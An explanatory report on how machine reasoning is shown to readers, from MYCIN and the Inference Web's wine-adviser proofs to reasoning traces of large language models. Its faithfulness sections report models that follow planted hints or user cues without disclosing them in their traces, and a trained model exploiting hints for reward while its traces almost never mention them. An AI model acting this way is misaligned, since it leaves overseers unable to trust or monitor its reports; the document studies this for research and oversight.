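# Full traces, filtered summaries and discourse-style explanations of machine reasoning, and which readers each one suits

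## What are the three ways of presenting machine reasoning?

Many computer programs reach an answer through a series of steps. A medical expert system applies rules to a patient's symptoms, a theorem prover derives a statement from axioms, and a language model may write several pages of text before it replies. People who rely on the answer often want to see how the program reached it, and designers can show them in three basic ways. A *reasoning trace* is the recorded sequence of steps between the question and the answer. A *filtered view* is a shorter version of the trace that omits, merges or summarises steps. A *discourse-style explanation* is connected text or dialogue written for a reader, and it need not follow the order of the trace.

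The choice goes back to the 1970s and MYCIN, an expert system for infectious diseases. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) recounts that MYCIN began with a debugging aid that printed the current rule in English, and that its developers then added commands for questioning the program. In the early 2000s, researchers at Stanford University built the Inference Web for the Semantic Web, a project to publish data in a form on which programs can reason. The Inference Web stored proofs, let users browse them and rewrote them into shorter explanations. McGuinness and Pinheiro added a component for explanatory dialogue (*Explaining Answers from the Semantic Web*, 2004). Developers of *large reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering, now face the same choice.

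### One wine recommendation in three forms

The Stanford group tried out the Inference Web on a wine adviser, which Hsu and McGuinness describe in *Wine Agent*. The user picks a dish or a type of course. If the user picks a dish, the program first infers the type of course. It then infers the colour, sugar, body and flavour of a suitable wine, and prints them with a link to an explanation. The program's knowledge is stored in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes (crab, seafood, seafood course) with statements about how they relate. A theorem prover called JTP draws the inferences.

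The proof below joins two fragments from the group's work. *A Proof Markup Language for Semantic Web Services* (Pinheiro da Silva, McGuinness and Fikes) gives part of a proof that the dish Tony's Specialty is seafood because it is crab. *DAML Query* (McGuinness and Fikes, 2003) starts from a seafood course and derives the colour of its wine. The combined proof is written here in seven lines of English and leaves out some of the prover's smaller steps.

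| Step | Reasoning trace | Basis of the step | Filtered view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Course C1 consists of Tony's Specialty and a wine, W1. | Assumption, from the diner's choice | |
| 2 | Tony's Specialty is a crab dish. | Fact from Tony's menu file | Tony's Specialty is a crab dish. |
| 3 | Every crab dish is a seafood dish. | Fact from the wine ontology | |
| 4 | Tony's Specialty is a seafood dish. | Follows from 2 and 3 | |
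| 5 | C1 is a seafood course. | Follows from 1 and 4, with the ontology's definition of a seafood course | So this is a seafood course. |
| 6 | The wine with a seafood course is white. | Fact from the wine ontology | Seafood courses take white wine. |
| 7 | W1 is white. | Follows from 1, 5 and 6 | So the wine should be white. |

A discourse-style explanation of the same answer could read:

> Have a white wine with this. Tony's Specialty is made with crab, and the wine guide recommends white with all seafood.

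The filter in the table keeps the order of the proof but removes three steps and every note on where a step came from. A filter for readers who only want to know what the answer depends on would keep different lines, namely steps 1, 2, 3 and 6, which the prover did not derive. The discourse-style version puts the conclusion first, invites a reply, and drops the labels C1 and W1, which mean nothing to a diner.

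The information the program needs for its answer depends on the question. A diner who asks how the adviser knows that the dish is crab wants *provenance*, or where the facts came from. For step 2, the source is Tony's menu file. Step 6 is more delicate because, as McGuinness and Pinheiro da Silva point out in *Infrastructure for Web Explanations*, a wine recommendation may come from a wine writer or from a shop that wants to clear its stock. A diner who asks why the adviser classified the course wants a *strategic explanation*, an account of the overall plan. The ontology attaches wine properties to types of course, so the program has to determine the type first.

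But if the diner asks why seafood calls for white wine at all, the seven steps don't contain the answer, because the prover took step 6 as given. They lack a *justification*, the domain reason why a step is valid. (The Inference Web papers use the word more loosely, for the proof steps themselves.) Southwick gives the example of the medical program MYCIN, which had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under seven. A trace can show that the program applied this rule, but the rule didn't include the reason for it, which is that the drug discolours young children's teeth.

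A system can offer more than one form. A *trace browser*, an interface for moving through a trace and asking about single steps, can show two lines first and let the reader expand them to all seven. Designers call this *progressive disclosure*, which means giving an overview first and detail only when the reader asks for it. The adviser's link to its explanation is a simple example.

### What a trace consists of

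In a rule-based expert system, the trace is a list of the rules that the program applied. Each rule states a conclusion and the conditions under which it holds. One such system, MYCIN, worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the conditions that would support it, prompting the user for information along the way. A user who typed WHY in reply to a question saw the chain of rules that linked the question to the conclusion being tested. Typing HOW after a conclusion showed the rules that had produced it.

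In a theorem prover, the trace is a proof. Pinheiro da Silva and McGuinness, in *Combinable Proof Fragments for the Web*, define an inference step as one application of a rule, which derives a conclusion from premises, and an axiom as a rule with no premises. The wine proof is then a tree with step 7 at the root and steps 1, 2, 3 and 6 as its leaves. The format of Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues stores more for each step than the table does: the conclusion, the rule, the premises, the values the prover substituted for variables, any source, the name of the prover and the date. In the Stanford files, the conclusion corresponding to step 4 is roughly "Tony's Specialty has type ?x", with "seafood" as the value of ?x. The rule is generalized modus ponens, which derives an instance of B from "if A then B" and the matching instance of A.

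All this detail lets a second program check the proof. It can test whether the conclusion fits the pattern of the rule, whether the number of premises is right, and whether every fact the prover took from outside has a source. The detail also makes documents long, and real proofs can easily have hundreds or thousands of steps.

With expert systems and theorem provers, the trace is the derivation itself, because the program reached its answer by carrying out the recorded steps. However, McGuinness and Pinheiro da Silva allow a fast prover to find the answer while a different prover supplies a proof that people can read. The readable proof is then a *post-hoc explanation*, which a program generates after the answer and which played no part in producing it. The proof may be valid, and a reader can check it line by line, but it may lack *faithfulness*, the degree to which a displayed trace or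 explanation reports what actually produced the answer.

Faithfulness is a much bigger problem for large reasoning models, because the text they generate before an answer may not be a record of their reasoning. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) outlines how these models work. After the usual language training, developers train the model on reasoning problems. It receives a question, generates intermediate text and finishes with a marked answer. Developers typically don't directly reward or penalize the intermediate text. A pair of markers separates this text from the answer, so software can easily extract and display it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) lists the markers for three current models.

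Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that it is not, and they start from the way the model runs. The model M reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), adds one token, and then begins afresh on the longer sequence:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here S₀ is the user's question and ⊕ means "append". Only the sequence carries information from one cycle to the next. Levy and colleagues compare this to solving a problem at a whiteboard when your memory resets every ten seconds and you can add one word each time. You would write down what you need for the next ten seconds, perhaps in a private shorthand, and leave out most of the calculation, so an onlooker could easily misread the board.

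Their arithmetic example makes the same point without a language model. A program that computes the sixth Catalan number (the Catalan numbers turn up in counting problems) might print 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It needed each number to compute the later ones, but the output doesn't show the formula that connects them. The program could also add 10 to every number it stores and subtract it at the end. The answer would still be 42, but a reader would misunderstand every number before it.

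If such a model is asked about Tony's Specialty, it may well write that crab is seafood and that seafood calls for white wine, and these sentences could match steps 3 and 6 of the prover's proof word for word. Step 7 of the proof depends on step 6 because the prover used step 6 to derive it. The model's answer may or may not depend on the sentence that matches step 6, and *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that only experiments can show whether it does.

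A software agent also takes actions. It runs a language model in a loop. When the model outputs a tool call, such as a search of a shop's stock, the surrounding program runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes the record of a run as containing the messages to the model, its responses, the tool calls, their results and the state of the surrounding program. It arranges this record in levels, with a session made up of turns, a turn made up of steps, and a step made up of messages. Each turn covers one user input and everything up to the reply, and each step covers one request to the model and what the agent does as a result.

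Monitoring software often stores the run as "spans" instead. A span in *A²E* (2026) is one operation with a start time, an end time, a status and a link to the operation that led to it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) puts a typical run at tens to a few hundred spans, and a representative run of a database assistant at 64. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes also recording policy decisions and the outcomes of human reviews for audits.

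If the wine adviser were an agent of this kind and could buy the bottle, its record would list the shops it searched, the prices it found and the order it sent. That is good evidence of what it did, but why it picked that bottle is harder to establish because the only evidence is the model's own text. The record of a long run is often incomplete too, because agents replace earlier messages with summaries to save space. Anyone who wants to know what text the model was working from at a given moment must then reconstruct the original messages.

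### Four readers

Suppose Tony has replaced the crab with beef but nobody has updated the menu file. The adviser still recommends a white wine, and every inference in its proof is valid.

A developer has to find the fault, and needs the individual steps with their premises to see that steps 4, 5 and 7 are sound and that the error is in step 2. A domain expert, here a sommelier, checks the substance. The sommelier cares about step 6 rather than generalized modus ponens, because a rule that covers all seafood may be too coarse regardless of what Tony is cooking. The lay user is the diner, who has to decide whether to order the white wine or ask the waiter first. An auditor arrives afterwards and must establish which version of the menu file the program read, who supplied it, and when the prover ran.

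Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, give a similar list for agents. Developers need detailed records, including errors and the state of the environment. Auditors need provenance, permissions and the version of the policy in force. Users need a clear account of the actions that matter and of what they can still change. Shi and DiFranzo doubt that one trace can serve all of them without translation. A full record may expose sensitive data, and a short summary may omit the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. They recommend a separate view for each role, all tied to the same underlying record.

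These roles depend more on the task than on the person, so a developer who asks a chatbot about a rash is a lay user. Each field also has more than one kind of expert and layperson. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an unusual treatment recommendation. The physician wants to know how it fits the biology, the patient wants the basics of the condition, and a hospital administrator may want to know about possible bias.

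### Three measures of success

A presentation can work for its reader in at least three senses. *Preference* is which version people like or say they would rather have. *Comprehension* is whether they understand how the program reached its answer. One test is to ask them what the adviser would recommend if the dish were oysters. *Correct judgement* is whether they accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

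Readers who like and understand an explanation don't always judge its conclusion correctly. A diner may enjoy the two-sentence explanation, follow it completely, correctly predict white wine for oysters, and then wrongly order white wine with beef. Another diner may find the full proof tedious and get lost at step 4, but look up the source of step 2, notice that the menu file is a year old and ask the waiter. Southwick was already worried about the first kind of case in 1991. He wrote that some explanations may leave a user happy with a conclusion but without the information needed to refute it, and he proposed judging explanations by whether the user can act on the conclusion or refute it.

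Measuring how well people judge answers takes more than one number. *False trust* is the share of the answers a user accepted as correct that were wrong. A diner who accepts twenty recommendations, three of them bad, has a false trust of 15 per cent. The good answers that people reject matter too, because a diner who rejected everything would have no false trust but would get no use out of the adviser. *Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Someone who feels 90 per cent sure of each verdict but is right 60 per cent of the time is badly calibrated, and an explanation that raises confidence without improving the verdicts makes this worse.

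## Why is a full record of the steps often a poor explanation?

A full trace often lists steps without the reasons for them, and it tends to be long and full of material that only the machine uses. A language model's trace may also fail to match what produced the answer. These faults can occur separately. A theorem prover's proof is faithful but can be very tedious, while a language model's readable paragraph may be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

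### Steps without reasons

MYCIN answered WHY and HOW questions from a record of the rules it had used and the goals it was pursuing, so its explanations only restated those rules.

In a made-up exchange based on one of MYCIN's real rules, the program is evaluating tetracycline for an infection and prompts the doctor for the patient's age. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that it is determining whether tetracycline is suitable, and prints the rule: if the patient is under seven, don't prescribe tetracycline. The doctor enters four, and MYCIN rules out the drug. The doctor then types HOW, which is a different question, but MYCIN prints the same rule with the patient's age filled in.

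Later systems could handle more kinds of question. Southwick recounts that in 1977 Scott and colleagues gave MYCIN a component that accepted questions in English. A user could ask whether the program had considered that the patient was a compromised host (someone with weakened defences against infection), or why it hadn't used rule 189. The component reduced the question to keywords, identified its type, looked up the answer in the trace or the rules, and filled in a template. Joe, a system that Wick and Slagle described in 1989, also recorded who had entered each piece of data and when. But both systems could give a reason only if someone had put it into the rules.

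William Clancey tried to build a tutoring system on MYCIN's rules, expecting that knowledge good enough for diagnosis would be good enough for teaching, but he soon found that it wasn't. An expert who writes a rule may have a whole chain of causes in mind, but the rule contains only the two ends of the chain.

In 1983 Clancey distinguished three kinds of knowledge behind a rule: structure, strategy and support. In the tetracycline rule, the structure is how the condition and conclusion fit into the program's categories, the strategy is to consider side effects before prescribing, and the support is the risk of discoloured teeth. MYCIN's trace could show the structure, but the program had no explicit record of the strategy or the support.

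A doctor who sees only the rule against giving tetracycline to young children, without the reason for it, can't tell how serious the harm would be. If the doctor knows that the drug stains teeth, they might sensibly break the rule for a four-year-old with a dangerous infection that no other drug will treat, because stained teeth are the smaller harm.

The missing strategy is easier to overlook, because it is hidden in the order of the rules. A program may ask about one thing before another only because its designer put one rule first. The trace shows the order but doesn't explain it. Clancey's later program, NEOMYCIN, therefore stored its plan separately, as a set of tasks and "metarules" for carrying them out. If a user asked why it mattered whether a patient had recently been in hospital, NEOMYCIN would answer that it was rounding out the diagnostic information with the patient's medical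 history. Southwick built something similar for a program about welfare benefits, which announced each topic before asking about it. For example, it said it was trying to show that John was unemployed, then asked whether he had a job. Southwick found that without such announcements, the questions often seemed unrelated to users.

William Swartout concentrated on the missing justifications. The designers of an expert system usually know why each rule holds when they write it, but they leave the reasons out of the program. In XPLAIN (1981), Swartout had a second program write the expert system. The designer first described the domain's facts and causal relationships, and the principles for acting on them. The generator then produced the working program and recorded how the principles it used were linked to the facts. If XPLAIN had produced MYCIN, the designers might have entered the fact about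 teeth and a principle about avoiding harmful side effects, and the rule for children under seven would have come with a link to both. Swartout took the idea further in a later project, Explainable Expert Systems. The main drawback of this approach is that somebody has to write down all the background knowledge, in a form that a program can use, before the system can give any advice.

Southwick sorts explanations of reasoning into three kinds and illustrates them with a program that attributes a dead engine to a clogged fuel filter. The *trace explanation* is that the driver reported spluttering and a rule connects spluttering with the filter. The *strategic explanation* is that the engine has three subsystems and the program checked the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed there. The *deep explanation* is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. Deep explanations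 supply what this report calls justification. The program can produce a trace explanation from its rules alone, but it needs an explicit representation of its own plan to produce a strategic explanation and a causal model of engines to produce a deep one.

Southwick also puts the difference in logical form. If a program uses the rules P → R and R → S to get from P to S, its trace consists of those two steps. A deep explanation of the first rule adds an intermediate link, P′:

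P → R because P → P′ and P′ → R

A deep explanation is made of further steps, and a reader could still ask why P leads to P′, so someone has to decide where to stop. Adding every missing reason to a trace would also make it longer, and traces are usually too long already.

### Text written for the machine

The traces of expert systems contained a lot of clutter. Southwick points out that they reproduced the variable names in the code, whether or not these meant anything to a user. They also included rules unrelated to the system's subject, such as medicine or engines. These rules handled internal bookkeeping, made the program faster or screened out unnecessary questions. Users had to know roughly how the rule base was organised to understand the output, and novices got the same text as the designer.

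Large reasoning models write their traces in ordinary language, which should help. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested this in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, using questions about people's careers, each with a list of dated facts. One question was which employer Stine Bosse worked for while also working for the company TDC. The correct answer is both Tryg and Alka, because her dates at each cover her time at TDC.

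The study compared four kinds of trace:

- The raw trace came from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. For the Bosse question it runs to about 270 words. It goes through nine other employers one at a time, and then debates whether "which employer" allows two answers.
- The summary came from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller language model, which had instructions to condense the R1 trace to under 100 words. For Bosse it takes three sentences.
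- The post-hoc explanation also came from GPT-4o-mini, which received the problem, the trace and the answer and had to explain the reasoning in detail.
- The rule-based trace, which the paper calls the "correct" trace, came from a simple procedure. It names the relation between the dates (here "during") and quotes the facts that settle the question.

The researchers recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and divided them into four groups of 25. Each group saw only one kind of trace, but all of them saw the same five questions and answers. After each example they rated statements about the trace from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end they rated how demanding the task had been. The paper reports these medians:

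| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Raw R1 trace | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | Rule-based trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand why the model concluded what it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
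| It was consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The raw trace scored lowest on every measure. Readers even rated it lowest for having no major gaps, although it omitted the least. They apparently perceive a gap when they can't follow the reasoning, whether or not anything is missing. The rule-based trace scored best on all six questions about the reasoning, but the explanation took less effort and the summary was less frustrating.

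The exact figures deserve some caution. The workload scores, at least, can't be ordinary medians, because the median of 25 whole-number ratings would be a whole number. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati's earlier paper *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) gives the statistical tests for each pair. The raw and rule-based traces differed significantly on every measure. The raw trace was significantly worse than the summary and the explanation on every measure except mental demand, where the differences could have been chance (p = 0.055 and p = 0.21).

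Developers might still want such unpopular text for training other models. In the other half of the study, the researchers trained four small language models on each kind of trace and tested them on new questions. Raw R1 traces led to the most accurate answers in three of the four models (Qwen3-8B was the exception). The rule-based traces, which people liked best, led to the worst results.

A trace can be false and still be useful in training. In a related experiment, Bhambri and colleagues deliberately paired correct answers with traces that named the wrong relation and the wrong facts. After this training, a small model (Qwen3-1.7B) answered 63.9 per cent of the career questions correctly, compared with 52.9 per cent after training on correct traces and 60.3 per cent after training without traces. On a set of real search queries, correct traces led to better results than incorrect ones,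 at 26.3 per cent and 20.3 per cent. The researchers suspect that the models learned the form of the traces but not their meaning.

The participants rated how well they understood the reasoning, but nobody tested whether they understood it or could spot a wrong answer. The questions were also easy. Two dated facts are enough for someone who wants to know where Stine Bosse worked in 2005, but a mathematician checking a difficult proof may need the steps that a summary drops. The study is good evidence about what lay readers find comfortable, the first of the three measures of success, but it provides only indirect evidence on comprehension and none on correct judgement.

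### Traces that may not match the computation

MYCIN's trace could be unhelpful, but the program had applied the rules it listed. With a large reasoning model, researchers have to check whether the trace matches what happened, usually by planting a hint.

The experimenter first asks the model a multiple-choice question and notes the answer. The experimenter then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model now switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch. The last step is to look for the hint in the trace. The faithfulness rate is then

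cases where the model switched and the trace mentions the hint ÷ all cases where the model switched

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested two models with six types of hint, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. When a hint had changed the answer, 25 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it. The traces that didn't mention the hint tended to be longer than those that did.

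Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. He put 498 questions to each of them, with and without hints, and in 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. The trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases overall, but the rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't consistently better. The type of hint made a big difference:

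| Hint | Share of switches the trace acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Young found that DeepSeek-R1 had a hint-acknowledgement rate of 74.8 per cent, almost twice the 39 per cent found by Chen and colleagues. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since then, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

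The method used to judge traces can greatly change how faithful they appear. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 traces and concluded that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that one number can capture. For the professor hint, 97.3 per cent of the traces counted as faithful under one method and 53.9 per cent under another. Under the first, a trace counts if it contains certain phrases, such as "the professor believes". The second uses a language model to judge whether the trace relies on the hint to reach its answer. A trace that mentions the professor in passing and then builds an unrelated argument for B passes the first test and fails the second. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers scored the traces.

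The rate also depends on which trials are counted. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran 9,154 trials on 11 models and reported that they mentioned the hint only 20.7 per cent of the time under normal conditions. This is far lower than Young's result, but it covers all trials, including those where the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, and so had no particular reason to mention it. In the main experiment, which combines normal conditions with two other sets of instructions, the models chose the hinted wrong answer in 1,281 of 5,788 trials, and about 70 per cent of those responses mentioned the hint. That figure is inflated, because the models were explicitly told to report hints in a third of the trials.

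The instruction was a poor remedy. It led every model to report the hints in the main experiment, but when Mehta gave it with questions that contained no hint, the models still reported one in 68.2 per cent of trials. In another test, accuracy fell from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent, and the models followed the misleading hints more often (53.2 per cent, up from 29.5). Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they nearly always answered yes. Mehta takes this as a sign of deliberate omission, but concedes that the question may have prompted the answer.

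More recent work has moved from exam questions to software agents, which pick up information from emails, notes and web pages. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on matters of opinion, such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each question came with a cue to the user's views, either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer them, such as a browsing history. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

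Gema and colleagues then asked how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. This is a stricter test than looking for a mention of the cue. They combine two rates to find the share of answers that follow the cue silently:

silent following = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue, and the trace records the decision in 60 per cent of those, then 20 per cent of all answers follow the cue with no record of the decision in the trace.

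In all 15 models, the trace recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the user's views. The gap between tool and message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models are unlikely to have misunderstood the raw material, because the 11 that took a separate test identified the user's side more than 80 per cent of the time. The gap is a problem for anyone who supervises agents. If the wine adviser were an agent and found a fondness for expensive Burgundy in the diner's old emails, its trace would be less likely to record the effect on its recommendation than if the diner had mentioned it directly.

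All these experiments ask whether something is missing from the trace. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, examined the steps that are there, and asked whether people can tell which of them led to which. They treated each sentence as a step. To find out whether a later step depends on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier step, kept everything else and let the model write the later step again. If M is the model, q the question and s₁, s₂ and so on the steps, then step c influences step t if

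M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀)

where ≉ means that the two outputs differ in meaning.

One example from the study is a school problem about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Participants had to choose which of four earlier steps the step "Each sprint is 60 meters." depended on. The correct answer is step C, in which the model writes only that it should break the problem down step by step. Without step C, the model continued with something else. Step B looks like the more obvious choice because it restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

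Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions and were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best participant scored 48 per cent. Neither a technical background nor spending longer on a question helped. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was correct only 40 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 37.8 per cent on text written by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 per cent on text written by Qwen3-32B.

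The test defines dependence narrowly. Deleting step B changes nothing in the example because the model can still get the 60 metres from the problem. A participant who chose B was right about where the information belongs in the argument, and wrong only about which deletion would change the next sentence. The problems were also so easy that the models solved all of them. The experiment therefore shows that the connections a reader sees between sentences are a poor guide to how the model used them, not that people misunderstand the mathematics in a trace. In the prover's wine proof, by contrast, the record lists the earlier steps that each step depends on.

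### What an unfaithful trace is still good for

Some researchers think the hint experiments make traces look worse than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Many traces that had failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, including more than half in some models. Letting the models generate more text also made them mention hints much more often, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. A hint can also affect the answer through the trace without being mentioned in it. For example, the professor's opinion may steer the model towards arguments for B, and those arguments may then produce the answer B. The trace doesn't show where the arguments came from, but it is still part of what caused the answer.

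Researchers can test whether a trace mentions everything that influenced the answer and, separately, whether the answer depends on the trace. They can test the second by altering the trace. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut traces short and removed steps to see whether a model needed them, and, according to Young, the results varied substantially from task to task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes another test, which inserts errors into the trace and measures whether they carry through into what the model writes next. It argues that the difficulty of the task affects how much the trace matters.

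In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends thinking of the trace more as a scratchpad for memory and planning than as the model's account of itself. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, so the trace may omit the hint when the test questions are easy. But the model may be unable to manage a long calculation or a complicated plan without the scratchpad, so what it writes there is likely to matter.

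An incomplete trace may still reveal a model's intentions. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a monitor doesn't need a trace that mirrors the computation exactly, only one that is informative about the behaviour it is looking for. His own results offer some support, since traces acknowledged hints about stolen answers and automatic graders far more often than hints about a supposed earlier answer. But training can make traces less informative. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, and Young reports that when the model learned to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. A suspicious passage in a trace is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

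Traces can also expose mistakes and odd decisions, sometimes in passages that a reader would happily skip. One question in the study by Bhambri and colleagues is about the French politician Gilbert Collard, and the facts supplied with it include a post as an Anglican bishop. In the raw trace, R1 dismisses this as a possible data error because it doesn't fit his known career. The dismissal did no harm here, and the short summary for the same question omits it. But a developer would want to know that the model sets aside facts it is given when they conflict with what it learned in training.

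Shortening an unfaithful trace doesn't make it more faithful. A summary can't recover a hint that the trace doesn't mention, and it may leave out one that the trace does mention. The final answer, which is the shortest version and the only one many users read, can omit even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4 per cent of them the trace mentioned the hint but the answer text didn't, and in another 11.8 per cent neither did. The answer mentioned a hint that was absent from the trace in only 0.5 per cent. Shorter versions can also introduce errors. The summary about Collard adds that he joined the party Reconquête after his time in the European Parliament, a claim that isn't in the raw trace.

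## How is a trace filtered, and what is lost?

A program can shorten a trace by dropping steps, merging several steps into one, hiding the steps that nobody has labelled, or having a language model rewrite the whole text. On the seven-step wine proof, most of these methods leave between one and five lines. The number of lines left is a poor measure of how much is lost, because one missing line can matter more than four others.

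### Dropping steps

The simplest filters keep some kinds of steps and remove the rest. Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues found that people who used or reviewed the Inference Web consistently wanted an easy way to see the facts behind a conclusion. A program can collect these facts by starting at the conclusion and working back through the premises until it reaches statements the prover took from outside. In the wine proof, this leaves steps 1, 2, 3 and 6.

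It can then replace these four facts with their sources: the diner, Tony's menu file and the wine ontology. For each source it can add details such as when it was last updated or whether anyone has certified it as reliable. That may be all some users want to know. The list of facts doesn't show how they lead to the answer, and in larger applications it can be long.

Other filters keep more of the reasoning. McGuinness and Pinheiro da Silva describe dropping intermediate results together with the axioms that support them. If the filter drops step 4 (the dish is seafood), it also drops step 3 (all crab is seafood), and five lines remain. The reader has to fill in that crab is seafood, which few people will find difficult.

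### Merging steps

A theorem prover uses small, general rules because they are efficient to implement, but a person would often take several of these steps at once. For example, the prover reaches step 4 by combining the fact that crab is a subclass of seafood with a half-finished statement, "if crab is a subclass of ?x, then Tony's Specialty has type ?x". A person would just think that the dish is crab and that crab is seafood.

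The Inference Web has rewriting rules, which the Stanford group call *tactics*, for replacing such sequences with larger steps. For example, a tactic can replace many uses of modus ponens with one use of class transitivity, which infers "every A is a C" from "every A is a B" and "every B is a C". A larger step is safe if it is what Pinheiro da Silva and McGuinness call a derivable rule, meaning that the prover's basic rules could always reach the same conclusion from the same premises, however long that took. The seven-step wine proof already contains one merged step of this kind, since it omits the half-finished statement.

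Tactics also draw on the axioms that define terms such as "subclass" in the ontology language. The Stanford group registered nine basic rules and 56 axioms for their prover. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, point out that the Inference Web papers don't describe the rewriting rules in detail. Furtado, Pinheiro and colleagues (2007), in *Abstracting Web Agent Proofs into Human-Level Justifications*, proposed a library of templates for replacing machine-level rules and axioms with ones that mean more to people.

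A fuller account of merging comes from mathematics. In the early 1990s Huang, in *The Presentation of Proofs at the Assertion Level*, distinguished three levels at which textbooks justify the steps of a proof. At the logic level, a textbook author names a rule of inference such as modus ponens. At the assertion level, the author applies a definition, axiom or theorem. At the proof level, the author justifies a whole passage at once, for instance by noting that it resembles an earlier proof. Textbooks rely heavily on the assertion level and hardly ever break such a step down into pure logic.

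Huang's example is the definition of a subset. If a is an element of U, and U is a subset of F, then a is an element of F. A mathematician would write this as one step, but a logic-level proof needs four lines between the definition and the conclusion:

| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| S₁ ⊂ S₂ ⇔ ∀x (x ∈ S₁ ⇒ x ∈ S₂) | Definition of a subset, for any sets S₁ and S₂ |
| U ⊂ F ⇔ ∀x (x ∈ U ⇒ x ∈ F) | The definition applied to U and F |
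| U ⊂ F ⇒ ∀x (x ∈ U ⇒ x ∈ F) | One direction of the equivalence |
| ∀x (x ∈ U ⇒ x ∈ F) | U is a subset of F |
| a ∈ U ⇒ a ∈ F | The previous line applied to a |
| a ∈ F | a is an element of U |

If *U* is the set of crab dishes, *F* is the set of seafood dishes, and *a* is Tony's Specialty, then the last line is step 4 of the wine proof.

Huang's program reads a proof from the beginning. For each line, it checks whether a single definition or theorem would produce that line from earlier lines it depends on. If so, it records that definition or theorem as the line's new reason. If several would work, it chooses the one that makes the most other lines unnecessary. Finally, it deletes every line that the conclusion no longer depends on.

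Treated in this way, the wine proof has five lines, because the general statements in steps 3 and 6 turn into reasons for other steps:

1. The course consists of Tony's Specialty and a wine. (Assumption)
2. Tony's Specialty is a crab dish. (Menu file)
3. It is a seafood dish. (All crab is seafood)
4. This is a seafood course. (Definition of a seafood course)
5. The wine is white. (Seafood courses take white wine)

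Real proofs shrink much more. Huang's program cut one machine-generated proof, which showed that a subgroup has the same unit element as the group containing it, from 134 lines to 15. Eleven of the 15 lines apply a definition or theorem, and expanding them back into pure logic gives a proof of only 43 lines. So about 90 of the lines removed were detours by the machine, and merging steps saved only the other 28. The program usually shortened neatly written proofs by about two thirds. Indirect proofs, in which most lines only help to derive a contradiction, became only about a third shorter and were still tedious.

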